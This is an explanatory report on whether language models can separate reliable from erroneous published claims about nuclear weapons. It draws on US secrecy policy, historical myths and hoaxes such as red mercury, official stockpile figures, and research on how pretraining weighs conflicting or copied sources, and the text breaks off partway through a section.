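# Whether language models can tell reliable from erroneous claims in the open literature on nuclear weapons

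## The open literature on nuclear weapons and the official silence about it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text and then write text in answer to questions. Those collections include a good deal of what people have published about nuclear weapons. Much of that writing is sound and some of it is wrong, and the governments that own the weapons decline to say which claims are correct on most of the disputed points. This report is about whether a model trained on that writing can tell the reliable claims from the erroneous ones.

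Historians and arms-control analysts want to know how far to trust a model's answer about an old warhead. People who work against the spread of nuclear weapons worry about untrained people who try to learn weapons work from public sources. Errors in those sources presumably slow such people down, and a model that could filter them out would remove that obstacle.

"Open literature" is the term used by the US Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories and plants that design and build American warheads. Officials used to write "public domain". The department's bulletin GEN-16, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), explains that they changed the term because "public domain" strictly means works free of copyright, and copyrighted books are also available to the public. Here, "open literature" covers everything on nuclear weapons that the public can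 read, whatever its accuracy or legal status.

### What the literature consists of

The open literature on nuclear weapons began with an official history. Shortly after the Second World War, the US government published a fairly detailed report on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some people thought it gave away too much, according to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997). Scientists and contractors pressed the government to release more, and in March 1946 a committee issued the first guide to what officials could declassify. By the time Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act that summer, some information about the bomb was already permanently public.

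The government has released declassified records ever since, sometimes many at once. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy, disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all US nuclear tests secret and released figures on plutonium production, as the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recounts. Old records often still carry their secrecy stamps because nobody struck them through on release. A "SECRET" stamp on a scanned page is therefore weak evidence that the page is still classified and no evidence of whether it is accurate.

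The rest of the open literature is unofficial. Textbooks cover nuclear physics and reactor engineering. Journalists publish interviews and leaks. Amateur researchers, some of whom are quite careful, request records and compare photographs with documents. Many web pages, including encyclopaedia entries, forum threads and enthusiasts' sites, repeat a figure from one of the other sources without citing it.

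### Five kinds of claim

All of these genres contain both reliable and erroneous claims, so genre alone is a poor guide. It is more useful to sort claims by whether they are true and who has vouched for them, which gives five groups: established physics, officially released facts, true but unconfirmed claims, outsiders' inferences of unknown accuracy, and errors or hoaxes.

Readers have about the best evidence there is for established physics. Textbooks from rival countries give the same half-life for plutonium-239, and any well-equipped laboratory can measure it again. Officials can also discuss this material. The federal rules on nuclear secrecy, Part 1045 of Title 10 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), start from the presumption that basic science is unclassified, along with most properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature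 and pressure. The presumption reverses for the behaviour of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion when that knowledge is useful mainly for weapons work, so there may be no public check on some claims about physics.

An officially released fact has a named authority and usually a date. It is strong evidence, though its strength depends on how candid and complete the government has been. Before December 1993, a count of announced US nuclear tests would have missed one in five of those conducted.

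Outsiders' inferences differ in that readers can examine the reasoning. When an analyst draws a conclusion about a weapon from photographs, a budget line and a calculation, a careful reader can check the arithmetic and question the assumptions, but cannot confirm the conclusion. The 1997 review group's distinction between scientific facts and technical information explains part of the difficulty. Scientific facts are unique, so skilled investigators anywhere can find them independently. Technical information, such as a method, device or process, need not be unique, since several routes may lead to the same result. An outsider's account can therefore be wrong about what American engineers did and still describe something workable, or be right about the history in outline and useless in practice. Writers on the subject do not always say whether by "accurate" they mean historically correct or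 technically workable.

Nothing decisive distinguishes an error or a hoax from a true claim until someone exposes it, for instance by showing that it conflicts with known physics or by getting the forger to confess.

The remaining group consists of claims that are true but that no official has confirmed. Even if several sources agree and a figure sounds plausible, a reader cannot know that the claim belongs in this group. A true unconfirmed claim, a lucky inference and an undetected mistake can look identical, and only someone with access to the secret record can tell them apart. The five categories also overlap, since an inference of unknown accuracy is either true or false, and an official release can move a claim from one category to another.

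### Restricted Data

In American law, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified or moved to another category. Ordinary national security information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. But the Department of Energy and its predecessors read the words "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act to mean that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, without any such decision. Officials call this "born classified", although the phrase appears nowhere in the Act, as the 1997 working group noted.

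The working group thought the idea had outlived its usefulness and wanted the burden of proof to fall on the person who classifies. The present rules partly do this. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification rules on it, and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Work by private citizens can become Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing and the department announces the decision in the Federal Register. The announcement does not have to give details.

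Information in a related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret, though the working group reported that people often ask whether "formerly" means that the secrecy has ended. Congress created the category in 1954 to give military planners access to information such as yields, stockpile numbers and storage sites, which they need for their work but which reveals little about design.

Information in either category can remain legally classified even after decades in public libraries. Under the rules on leaks in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, an unauthorized disclosure never automatically declassifies information. If the disclosure is sufficiently "authoritative or credible", a senior official must consider declassification but may refuse it.

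The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have let a long list of regulations lapse unless the Secretary renewed them, including these rules, in Part 1045, after five years. The department withdrew that rule on 9 July after critical comments, but an identical proposal remained pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). On 10 August 2026, the continuously updated online version of the regulations still contained both the rule on leaks and the one on comment.

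### The no-comment policy

A person with access to nuclear secrets who sees such information in the open literature must not "confirm or expand upon" its classification status or its technical accuracy. The 2014 version of this rule, which GEN-16 quotes, applied to classified information. Since the department rewrote Part 1045 in 2018, the rule has also applied to information that the person suspects is classified.

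GEN-16 defines a comment as any activity, not only speech, that would let an outsider locate the secret information or confirm that it is secret or technically accurate. A training briefing of the same title, which the Department of Energy issued in October 2014, gives examples. An employee who follows a link to a public page with secret information in its third paragraph may read the page, bookmark it or send the link to a colleague with "FYI", but sending it with "Check out paragraph 3" is a comment. An employee may also own a book that contains secrets, lend it and list it in a bibliography, but a copy with margin notes about the accuracy of its technical details counts as a comment. So does a folder that holds only public documents containing secrets, because it shows the next reader which documents contain them.

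The policy also forbids disparaging a claim. In the briefing, accuracy includes whether something will or will not work, and one example of a forbidden reply is "I hope terrorists read that article, because the design was a joke." This has large consequences for the literature, because an expert with a clearance who spots a glaring error in a secret subject area cannot correct it, just as they cannot confirm a claim that is true.

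The official silence has exceptions. Employees who give talks or interviews as part of their job may comment on a specific point they know is unclassified, and the department can speak officially when safety or public health requires it. Officials also have to be careful about when they decline to answer, since refusing to answer only some questions can reveal a secret.

The department says in GEN-16 that commenting on published information risks greater damage to national security than the publication alone. On this view, part of what the government protects is the knowledge of which published claims are correct. Suppose that a foreign weapons programme has collected five published accounts of the same thing, no two of them compatible. It may have to spend money and years to find out which one to believe, if any. If an American weapons scientist confirmed one of them, the programme would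 have its answer, even though no new fact about the weapon had entered the literature. The 1997 review group also advised against declassifying information simply because it had leaked, since classification may still have some protective value, if only against fewer adversaries.

A cleared person who intentionally verifies the secrecy or technical accuracy of such information to an outsider faces administrative, civil or criminal penalties under GEN-16, depending on how serious the act was. Part 1045 appears milder because it reserves civil and criminal penalties for conduct that results in misclassification. For other violations it mentions administrative sanctions, which range from a reprimand to dismissal. Neither text sets a fine or a prison term. The no-comment rule binds people with access to the secrets, so a hobbyist who guesses in public does not break it, but people who know whether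 the guess is right are not allowed to confirm or deny it.

### The yield of the B-53 bomb

The B-53 thermonuclear bomb was at one time the most powerful weapon in the American arsenal. Its yield was 9 megatons, meaning that it would release as much energy as nine million tons of TNT. That figure was officially secret until 20 November 2014, when the Departments of Defense and Energy jointly declassified it. *Classified and Public*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, pointed out that publications had already given the figure for decades. One of them was a 1997 web page.

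The 1997 version of Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, already required officials to consider whether a fact was so widely known that keeping it secret would make the classification system look foolish. It also presumed, as the current version does, that the yields of specific weapons were classified. Both provisions applied to the B-53 for nearly seventeen years before the release, so wide publicity was evidently not a sufficient reason to declassify.

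After the release, government employees could acknowledge the number without penalty, and reviewers no longer had to black it out of historical documents. Outsiders now had official confirmation of a figure that was already in the reference books. A reader in 2013 who believed the yield was 9 megatons was right, but could rely only on agreement among publications that might all have copied one another. The same reader would have been just as confident in a wrong number that had been copied as often.

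One case can't show that widely repeated numbers tend to be correct. To estimate how often official releases confirm figures in the open literature, someone would have to collect the releases that contradicted those figures as well as those that matched them. Even then, the sample would contain only facts that the government was willing to release.

### What a language model can know about a disputed claim

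A model first processes this literature in pretraining. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or part of a word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely, repeating the process over an enormous corpus. The scoring does not directly depend on truth, so if a page contains a false sentence, the model is trained to predict that sentence.

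In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This stage shapes how the model answers and reasons, and which requests it refuses.

Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. The system looks up documents on the web or in a database, and the model uses them to write its answer. Retrieval can supply sources that the training text lacked, but it draws on the same literature, which mixes reliable and erroneous claims.

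Sorting and calibration are two measures of how well a model judges the claims it has taken in. Sorting means giving true claims more credence than false ones when both appear in the sources. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% should be true. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it assigns 60% to every true claim and 55% to every false one, it sorts perfectly but is badly calibrated. A model that answers "50%" to everything, on a list where half the claims are true, is perfectly calibrated but cannot sort at all. To measure either, an examiner needs an answer key, the set of correct answers used to score the model's judgements.

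Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other sources available, such as a search engine and a library. The person of most concern is a novice, someone without professional training in nuclear science or weapons work. If a novice can solve three problems out of ten with a search engine alone and five with a search engine and a model, the uplift is two problems. A model that only repeated what the search engine would have found might save time but add little else.

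A model can be trained thoroughly on the literature and still be unable to determine the right answer, as an invented example shows. The country of Valdoria once built a bomb called the Heron. Forty web pages put the number built at 120, and three put it at 75. All forty rely on a 1983 magazine article whose author guessed from the size of the factory. The other three rely on a retired clerk's memoirs. The Valdorian government has never released the number.

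A model trained on these pages can correctly answer that most sources give 120 and a few give 75, which anyone can verify by counting. If asked how many Herons Valdoria really built, the model may well answer 120 in the same assured tone, but nobody outside the Valdorian government can check that answer. Even if the true number were 75, the journalist could have made the same guess, and all forty-three pages could read exactly as they do now. Training on them would then produce an internally identical model that gave the same answer, even though the answer would be wrong.

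The forty pages are no stronger evidence for 120 than a single page, because thirty-nine of them are copies. If a source is twice as likely to report 120 when the true figure is 120 as when it is 75, one such source doubles the odds in favour of 120. Forty independent sources would multiply the odds by about a trillion. But the copies would repeat 120 whatever the truth was, so all forty pages together only double the odds. Even doubling is generous, because the original figure was one man's estimate from the size of a building.

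To do better, the model would need something in its sources that depends on the real number. For example, the Valdorian archives might release invoices showing that the factory bought 80 sets of tail fins over the life of the programme, one set per bomb. The invoices wouldn't state how many Herons there were, but a model that connected them with the question would have good reason to prefer 75, even though forty pages give the other figure and only three give 75.

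## How errors enter the literature and why they stay

### Copying

The forty web pages about the Heron bomb were invented, but a real story about Kyoto spread in much the same way. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, kept Kyoto off the atomic bomb target list. Journalists and website authors have often said he did so because he had honeymooned there. An actor read this while preparing to play Stimson in the film *Oppenheimer* (2023) and told the director, who let him put it in the script.

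In *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2023) found no mention of the honeymoon story in Stimson's autobiography, several biographies or a database of scholarly articles. Stimson married in 1893, but the only trips to Kyoto that Wellerstein could document were in 1926 and 1929. The earliest newspaper article he found that mentioned a honeymoon there was from 2002. Neither its author nor the journalists who repeated the story in 2006 and 2008 named a source. Wellerstein guessed that a journalist had made up the detail as a flourish.

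He was right that the honeymoon story was false but wrong about where it began. *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (Writers in Kyoto, 2025) traces it to the 1986 memoir of Edwin Reischauer, a former US ambassador to Japan. Reischauer mentioned the honeymoon in a sentence praising the research of his friend Otis Cary, so readers could easily suppose that Cary had established it. Stimson's letters to his fiancée show that the couple planned a canoe trip in New Brunswick, Canada.

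Claims that spread like this leave some traces. Nobody cites a source, and the claim is missing from the work of people who had the records and good reason to mention it. Copyists also repeat one another's mistakes. In 2010 the Pentagon published the history of the US nuclear stockpile and gave its 1967 peak as 31,255 warheads. A Pakistani newspaper's version of Reuters' *US says nuclear arsenal includes 5,113 warheads* (2010) has 31,225. Anyone who prints 31,225 today probably took it from that story or from a copy of it, whatever source they cite. Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscript descends from which. A model that had read all the copies might be able to do this too, but only where someone had made a copying mistake, because accurate copies of a wrong number give no sign that they share a source.

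Corrections don't always reach people who read the earlier version. In 1975 Cary published an essay based partly on a Kyoto hotel register, where he had found the Stimsons on 2 October 1926 and again from 30 October to 4 November. The later guests were another family called Stimson. The 1987 reprint omitted the second stay without a note, as Writers in Kyoto discovered, so readers of the 1975 version still see both stays. Wellerstein also made an error in the article that debunked the honeymoon story. He has Stimson arriving in Kyoto on 6 October and sightseeing "the next day, October 3", apparently because he mistook the hour in the diary entry "Kyoto at 6" for a date. The two dates contradict each other, so a careful reader can catch the error without consulting another source.

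### Red mercury

The story of Stimson's honeymoon spread without anyone needing to profit from it, but red mercury was a swindle. Its sellers described it as a secret Soviet substance that would make nuclear weapons cheap or much more powerful, and no such substance exists. The Sunday Times article *Red Mercury* (1992) reported that it had fetched up to £1 million a pint on the black market. The article also said that many Western scientists already considered it a hoax, but that there was growing evidence that Iraq and Libya believed in it.

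Press coverage helped to create the trade in "red mercury". According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), Western newspapers picked up the story, buyers around the world began asking for the substance, and criminals then found something to sell them. The blog quotes a 1997 article that gave an asking price of $100,000 to $300,000 a kilogram. It also repeats reports that "red mercury" had once been a Soviet codename for a real weapons material. If so, a buyer who checked only the name would have become more convinced that the substance was real.

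Scientists exposed the hoax by testing what the dealers sold. According to Soldier of Fortune, a military adventure magazine and a weak source, the samples turned out to be mercuric oxide or something like a household antiseptic, and a Russian government commission declared the substance a hoax in 1992. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, provided better evidence in 1998, when they published a paper in a chemistry journal explaining that there was no such substance. They were presumably free to publish because denying that it existed revealed nothing about real weapons.

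The trade continued anyway. ChemEd X's *The Doomsday Scam by C. J. Chivers* (2015), which discusses a *New York Times Magazine* article, suggests that repeated debunking had only made red mercury seem more powerful and raised its price. Nye's *ISIS just became the latest victim of the red mercury hoax* reports that when the Islamic State went looking for red mercury, the object involved looked exactly like one that a Turkish news agency had called a red-mercury warhead in 2013. Samuel Cohen, a Manhattan Project physicist known as the father of the neutron bomb, argued vocally in the 1990s that red mercury was real, so a reader who judged the claim by its supporters' credentials could have gone badly wrong. According to Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, he is the main reason that some people still believe in it.

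The descriptions were a better guide, because they conflicted. The *Sunday Times* described a compound of mercury and antimony oxides with a price per pint, as if it were a liquid, while some buyers received vials of red powder. People who have handled a real chemical tend to agree on what it looks like and what is in it. A model could detect the conflict, but it hardly needs to, because it can repeat the many debunkings that scientists and journalists have published.

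### Operation Merlin

A dealer in red mercury has to fool only the buyer, while an intelligence service that plants a false document must also fool the buyer's engineers.

In early 2000 the CIA sent a Russian émigré scientist to Vienna to give Iranian officials deliberately flawed plans for a component of a nuclear weapon. The operation, Merlin, is unusually well documented because in 2015 the US government prosecuted a former CIA officer, Jeffrey Sterling, for leaking it to the *New York Times* reporter James Risen. The scientist testified for nearly three hours, and the Associated Press reported in *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* that he had had trouble finding the Iranians' address.

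According to the trial exhibits that Digital Journal described, the CIA took a working Russian design, altered it and omitted some of it. It attached a list of very specialised parts. If Iran tried to buy any of them, American intelligence would know that Iranian engineers were using the plans. The operation was meant both to waste Iran's time and to reveal what Iran was doing.

The Iranians never replied, according to Porter's *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin* (2015). Their silence doesn't show whether they spotted the flaw, learned something from the correct parts, or threw the papers away. Risen had written that the émigré saw a flaw immediately, and the CIA hoped the testimony and its declassified cables would disprove this, as Middle East Eye's *'Operation Merlin'* recounted. Much of that article's opening matches Porter's almost word for word, so the two count as one account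 of the trial despite appearing in different publications. The jury convicted Sterling on nine counts, as a Common Dreams opinion piece (2015) noted, but the verdict concerned the leak, not whether the operation had worked.

This kind of forgery is hard for an outsider to detect because the forger starts with a genuine document and changes as little as possible, so most of it agrees with what the reader already knows. An expert might notice the flaw, but other readers need to know where the document came from. In this case the public learned that from Risen's reporting, and the trial records confirmed it fifteen years after the handover.

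The CIA handed over the plans privately, whereas people who write falsehoods for chatbots to find have to publish them. The reporting on the trial doesn't show that the plans ever entered the open literature. The case is good evidence that governments forge technical documents about nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show how many forgeries are in public circulation. It also cast doubt on documents that may have been genuine. According to emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015), diplomats told Bloomberg that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors nuclear programmes, would probably review the intelligence they had received about Iran.

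### Gaps in the record

In Truthout's *CIA Tried to Give Iraq Nuclear Plans Just Like Iran*, a commentator apparently tried different words in the gaps that censors had left in a CIA cable and found that one pair looked "slightly crowded". From this and arguments about American motives, the commentator concluded that the CIA had a plan for Iraq similar to the one for Iran. Readers of the article can see that this evidence is thin, since several words may fit the same space. But the guess appears as fact in the headline, and people who repeat only the headline will pass it on as fact.

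When an author infers a claim from a redacted record, the first version usually shows the reasoning and includes qualifiers such as "probably" or "must have been". Later versions drop both the reasoning and the qualifiers. A model could in principle identify the claim as a guess, but only if it has had access to the first version.

The US government has never released the engineering specifications of the first atomic bombs, so dozens of historians have had to infer how the weapons worked, according to a 2008 *New Yorker* profile excerpted in History News Network's *A truck driver uncovers secrets about the first nuclear bombs*. Most of them came to describe the internal layout of one of the two bombs in the same way. John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver and former commercial photographer without a college degree, persuaded other researchers that this account was wrong.

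Coster-Mullen began in 1993 with a plan to sell small models of the bombs for the fiftieth anniversary of their use. He had noticed mistakes in the models already on the market, so he drove 1,300 miles to a museum in Los Alamos to see full-size replicas. He never sold a model, but the brochure he meant to include grew into a 431-page book, as MPR News' *North Korea designed a nuke. So did this truck driver* (2017) recounts. Over the years he compared photographs with declassified documents and went to veterans' reunions to interview people who had worked on the bombs. In *Deconstructing The Bomb*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, he said he had used only open sources.

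Far more books gave the older account, but if the later authors took it from the earlier ones, their agreement added little, as with the copied pages about the Heron. Coster-Mullen went back to evidence that depended on the bombs themselves, such as photographs, rather than on what historians had agreed. This method can reveal an error of inference whenever some surviving detail conflicts with it, but somebody has to think to compare the two, which in this case took about half a century.

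Researchers accepted his account because they found his reasoning convincing. No official has confirmed it. NPR's reporter tried to ask several former weapon designers whether it was accurate, but none wanted to comment publicly.

### People who know and don't say

The no-comment policy leaves designers with clearances little choice but to stay silent, so a reader can't conclude anything from their failure to object to a claim. This is easy to forget, because on most subjects specialists would probably have protested a glaring error within a few decades.

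Where secrecy doesn't apply, people who know the facts can reject errors bluntly. History News Network's *Atomic veterans group lashes out at author of "Last Train to Hiroshima"* reports that a group of veterans publicly attacked Charles Pellegrino's book about Hiroshima, which alleged an accident with the bomb. The official historian at Los Alamos said that no accident had occurred and compared the book to science fiction. Coster-Mullen also called it a work of fiction. These objections are now in the open literature too, and a model can find them alongside the claims.

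But a denial doesn't always stop a false story, even when it comes from the person best placed to make it. Before the honeymoon story, many people in Japan credited the Harvard art historian Langdon Warner with saving Kyoto. Warner earnestly denied it, but after his death his admirers still put up memorials to him in Nara and Kamakura, as Cary recounts in JapanVisitor's *Otis Cary Saving Kyoto in World War II*. They may have taken his denials for modesty.

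Experts also stay silent when a claim seems too trivial to refute. Wellerstein thinks this is a particular problem for Wikipedia, whose editors may find several weak sources for a myth but no good source that explicitly rejects it. A Wikipedia editor removed the honeymoon claim the day after Wellerstein published his article.

### The stockpile estimates

Sometimes a government releases information it had kept secret, and then anyone can check outsiders' estimates against it. The size of the US nuclear stockpile was secret for decades. Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts* recounts that when two researchers, Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin, published an estimate in 1984, alarmed officials called them in to ask where they had got the numbers.

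On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon released the official count in a fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The United States had 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The latest outside estimate, 5,100, was 13 too low. In *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Hans Kristensen compared the official number with the estimate of 5,200 that he and his colleague Robert Norris had made in February 2009. Their estimate was 87 too high, an error of less than 2%. It may have been more accurate for the month they made it. The fact sheet gives 5,273 warheads for September 2008, so if the stockpile shrank steadily over the following year, it held slightly more than 5,200 in February.

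Kristensen also seems to have known roughly how far off he might be. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion*, apparently written before the release, he argued that it could hardly matter if outsiders were off by 10 to 100 warheads. Errors of 13 and 87 both fall within that range.

The Pentagon then withheld the number again until 2014. Kristensen reported in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the official figure for September 2013 was 4,804 warheads, compared with an estimate of 4,650. The error of 154 warheads, about 3%, was larger than before but still small.

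Shortly before that release, Donald Cook, who ran the US government's warhead programme, gave the public a less accurate number than outsiders had. He told a conference that the stockpile had shrunk by 87% since its peak in 1967, which would have left 4,063 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* reports that Kristensen noticed that this didn't fit his own estimate and asked Cook, who said he had misspoken. The correct figure was 85%, from which ExchangeMonitor (2014) calculated a stockpile of about 4,688. This is approximate, because any stockpile between roughly 4,530 and 4,845 warheads rounds to an 85% reduction. A journalist who trusted Cook's first remark would have reported a number more than 700 warheads too low.

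These results show that careful outsiders can get very close to a secret number, but official statements helped them. Officials had announced in 2004 that they would cut the stockpile "nearly in half", and in 2007 by another 15%. The estimate of 4,650 rested partly on a statement by Cook. The government gives fewer such clues about how a warhead works, so the accuracy of the stockpile estimates is weak evidence that outsiders' claims about design are accurate.

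The estimates also show how accurate numbers can appear to conflict. Norris and Kristensen (2010) estimated in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* that the United States had about 2,468 operational warheads in 2010. The stockpile, which includes reserves, held 5,113, and Kristensen put the total at close to 9,600, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Writers can call any of these "the US arsenal". If they don't define the term, a reader or a model may try to decide which figure is correct, when all three are reasonable counts of different sets of warheads.

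### What corrected errors have in common

In all of these cases, the people who corrected an error had evidence that didn't come from the error. Stimson wrote his letters decades before anyone told the honeymoon story, and the chemists who tested red mercury didn't have to rely on its sellers' claims. Kristensen could catch Cook's slip only because he had already made his own estimate. Warner, by contrast, had only his word, and his admirers preferred to believe the story.

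Official release is the other reliable way to settle a dispute, and it spares readers from having to judge the evidence themselves. Anyone can compare an estimate of 5,100 warheads with an official count of 5,113, while few people can assess an argument based on old photographs of a bomb. But governments choose what to release, and they release totals and dates far more readily than technical details. The records of Operation Merlin came out because prosecutors needed them in court.

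An error about weapon design can easily lack both remedies. The relevant objects are locked away, experiments are out of reach, and officials won't comment, so the error could remain in the literature indefinitely. The known cases can't show how common this is, because they are known only through the evidence that exposed them.

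## What training does with conflicting claims

The open literature mixes errors with true claims, usually with nothing to mark which is which. Pretraining doesn't distinguish them either, because it scores the model only on how well it predicts the text.

### Predicting text means matching frequencies

Suppose ten texts in a training corpus give the year in which Valdoria, an invented country, first tested its Heron bomb. Seven give 1951 and three give 1952, in sentences that are identical up to the year. When the model reaches the year, it has to divide its probability between 1951 and 1952 because nothing before that point identifies which text it is in.

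The training program scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss. This is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word 100%, the loss is zero. If it gave the word 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. For a model that gives a probability of *q* to 1951 and the rest to 1952, the average loss over the ten texts is

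*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

Training pushes this number down. The slope of the curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. So the model does best by giving 1951 a probability of 70%, exactly its share of the texts. The same calculation works for any other share. Other answers cost more:

| Probability given to 1951 | Average loss |
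|---|---|
| 16% | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 97% | 1.07 |

The formula does not include the real year of the test, so a model trained on these ten texts has the lowest loss at 70% whether Valdoria tested the Heron in 1951 or 1952.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the argument. It takes all the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares the total probability the model gives them with their share of the corpus. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down slightly would lower the loss. Training should therefore bring the totals close to the shares in the text, if the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments.

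A user doesn't see that the model gives 1951 a probability of 70%. If the system always picks the most probable word, it answers 1951 every time. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it answers 1951 in about seven conversations out of ten and 1952 in the rest, just as fluently.

### Copies count as votes

Now suppose that the date 1951 in all seven texts comes from the same book, while the other three texts were written independently. Assume too that 1951 and 1952 are the only candidates and equally likely at the outset, and that an independent source gets such a year right 70% of the time. Each independent source then multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

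A reader who mistakes all ten texts for independent sources counts seven for 1951 and three for 1952. Three on each side cancel out, and the remaining four give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so this reader should be about 97% sure of 1951. A reader who knows that the seven share the book as their source counts one source for 1951 and three for 1952. The same arithmetic then gives odds of (3/7)², or about 0.18 to 1, which makes the probability of 1951 about 16%. If someone discovered that the other three texts also shared a source, each date would have one source, and the probability would return to 50%.

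The model's 70% falls between the two readers' figures of 97% and 16%, and still favours the copied year. Pretraining also discourages the informed reader's better answer, since a model that gave 1951 a probability of 16% would have more than twice the loss of one that matched the frequencies.

A developer can reduce the problem by deleting duplicate pages before training. This removes exact copies, but a simple duplicate filter will miss a journalist's retelling of the book in new words. Writers who repeat a claim often don't name their source, as with the story of Stimson's honeymoon, so neither a filter nor a model has a citation to follow.

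But the calculation depends on the ten sentences being identical up to the year. In practice, the text before a claim differs from page to page, and the model can use the differences. If the three independent texts cite the Valdorian archives and the seven copies cite nothing, the model can lower its loss further by predicting 1952 after a passage full of archive references and 1951 elsewhere. Training then favors learning which kinds of text go with which year, but it doesn't yet favor giving the archival year when a user simply asks when the test was.

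### Learning which sources to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a preference for reliable sources can arise by itself. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they mostly replaced with meaningless aliases. Some training texts asked and answered a question about an alias, for example that "xyz" was a queen. Separate texts defined the alias, for example as Cleopatra, and each definition contained one of two random six-character strings, standing for its source. Definitions with one string always fitted the answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the other never did. For example, a definition with the second string might identify "abc"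 as Socrates when, according to the answers, "abc" lived in the United Kingdom.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, some with one string and some with the other, and left out the questions and answers. All the new definitions were correct, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for favouring either string. Yet when asked about the new people, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable string. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it held up over 20 runs with fresh strings and aliases. It appeared in models with a billion parameters or more and grew with model size. When each string instead came with correct definitions half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them.

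So a model can learn from ordinary training how reliable a source has been and apply that to new claims, without being told that sources differ. This is the best evidence that pretraining might do more than track how often each claim appears. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and they say the effect still has to be reproduced with the kind of text that developers use for real models. One of their results is also hard to interpret. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new string than on those with the reliable one. They were unsure why, but the result looks more like the model discounting the unreliable source than favoring the reliable one.

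Another result matters more for nuclear history. In one version of the experiment, the reliable string was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable string more than the few true ones with the unreliable string. Relying on a source's record is sensible when a reader has no other evidence, but here the questions and answers in the training text contradicted the false definitions. A model that does this would be especially likely to absorb a mistake in an otherwise careful memoir, or an official's slip at a conference.

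Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labels had a much larger effect on what a model stores. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose details each appeared 100 times during training. The other seven eighths, which they called junk, drew on a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in the text. Compared with training without junk, the model stored up to 20 times less about the first group. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful text, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. With the marker and 300 appearances instead of 100, the loss disappeared. They compare the marker to a website's domain name, and suggest that developers add domain names to their training text so that models can learn which sites are rich in knowledge.

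The junk in this experiment consisted of facts that came up too rarely to be worth storing, not false claims, so the result does not show that a model learns to ignore bad sources. When the researchers made the junk highly repetitive by drawing it from only 1,000 people, it did not impair the model's learning of the useful facts. The model therefore learned from the marker which texts contain facts that will come up again. By that standard, a widely copied error is more worth storing than a true figure from a rarely quoted memoir. If forty pages give 120 Herons and three give 75, the same mechanism that helps a model remember Wikipedia could help it remember the figure of 120.

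### Truthfulness as a style

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't mention a source, so the model needs some way to choose between the answers different kinds of writers would give. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers by shared features, such as a formal tone or agreement on certain facts. If the writers who tend to be right have enough in common, the model can represent them as a type, which the paper calls a truthful persona, and answer as one of them would.

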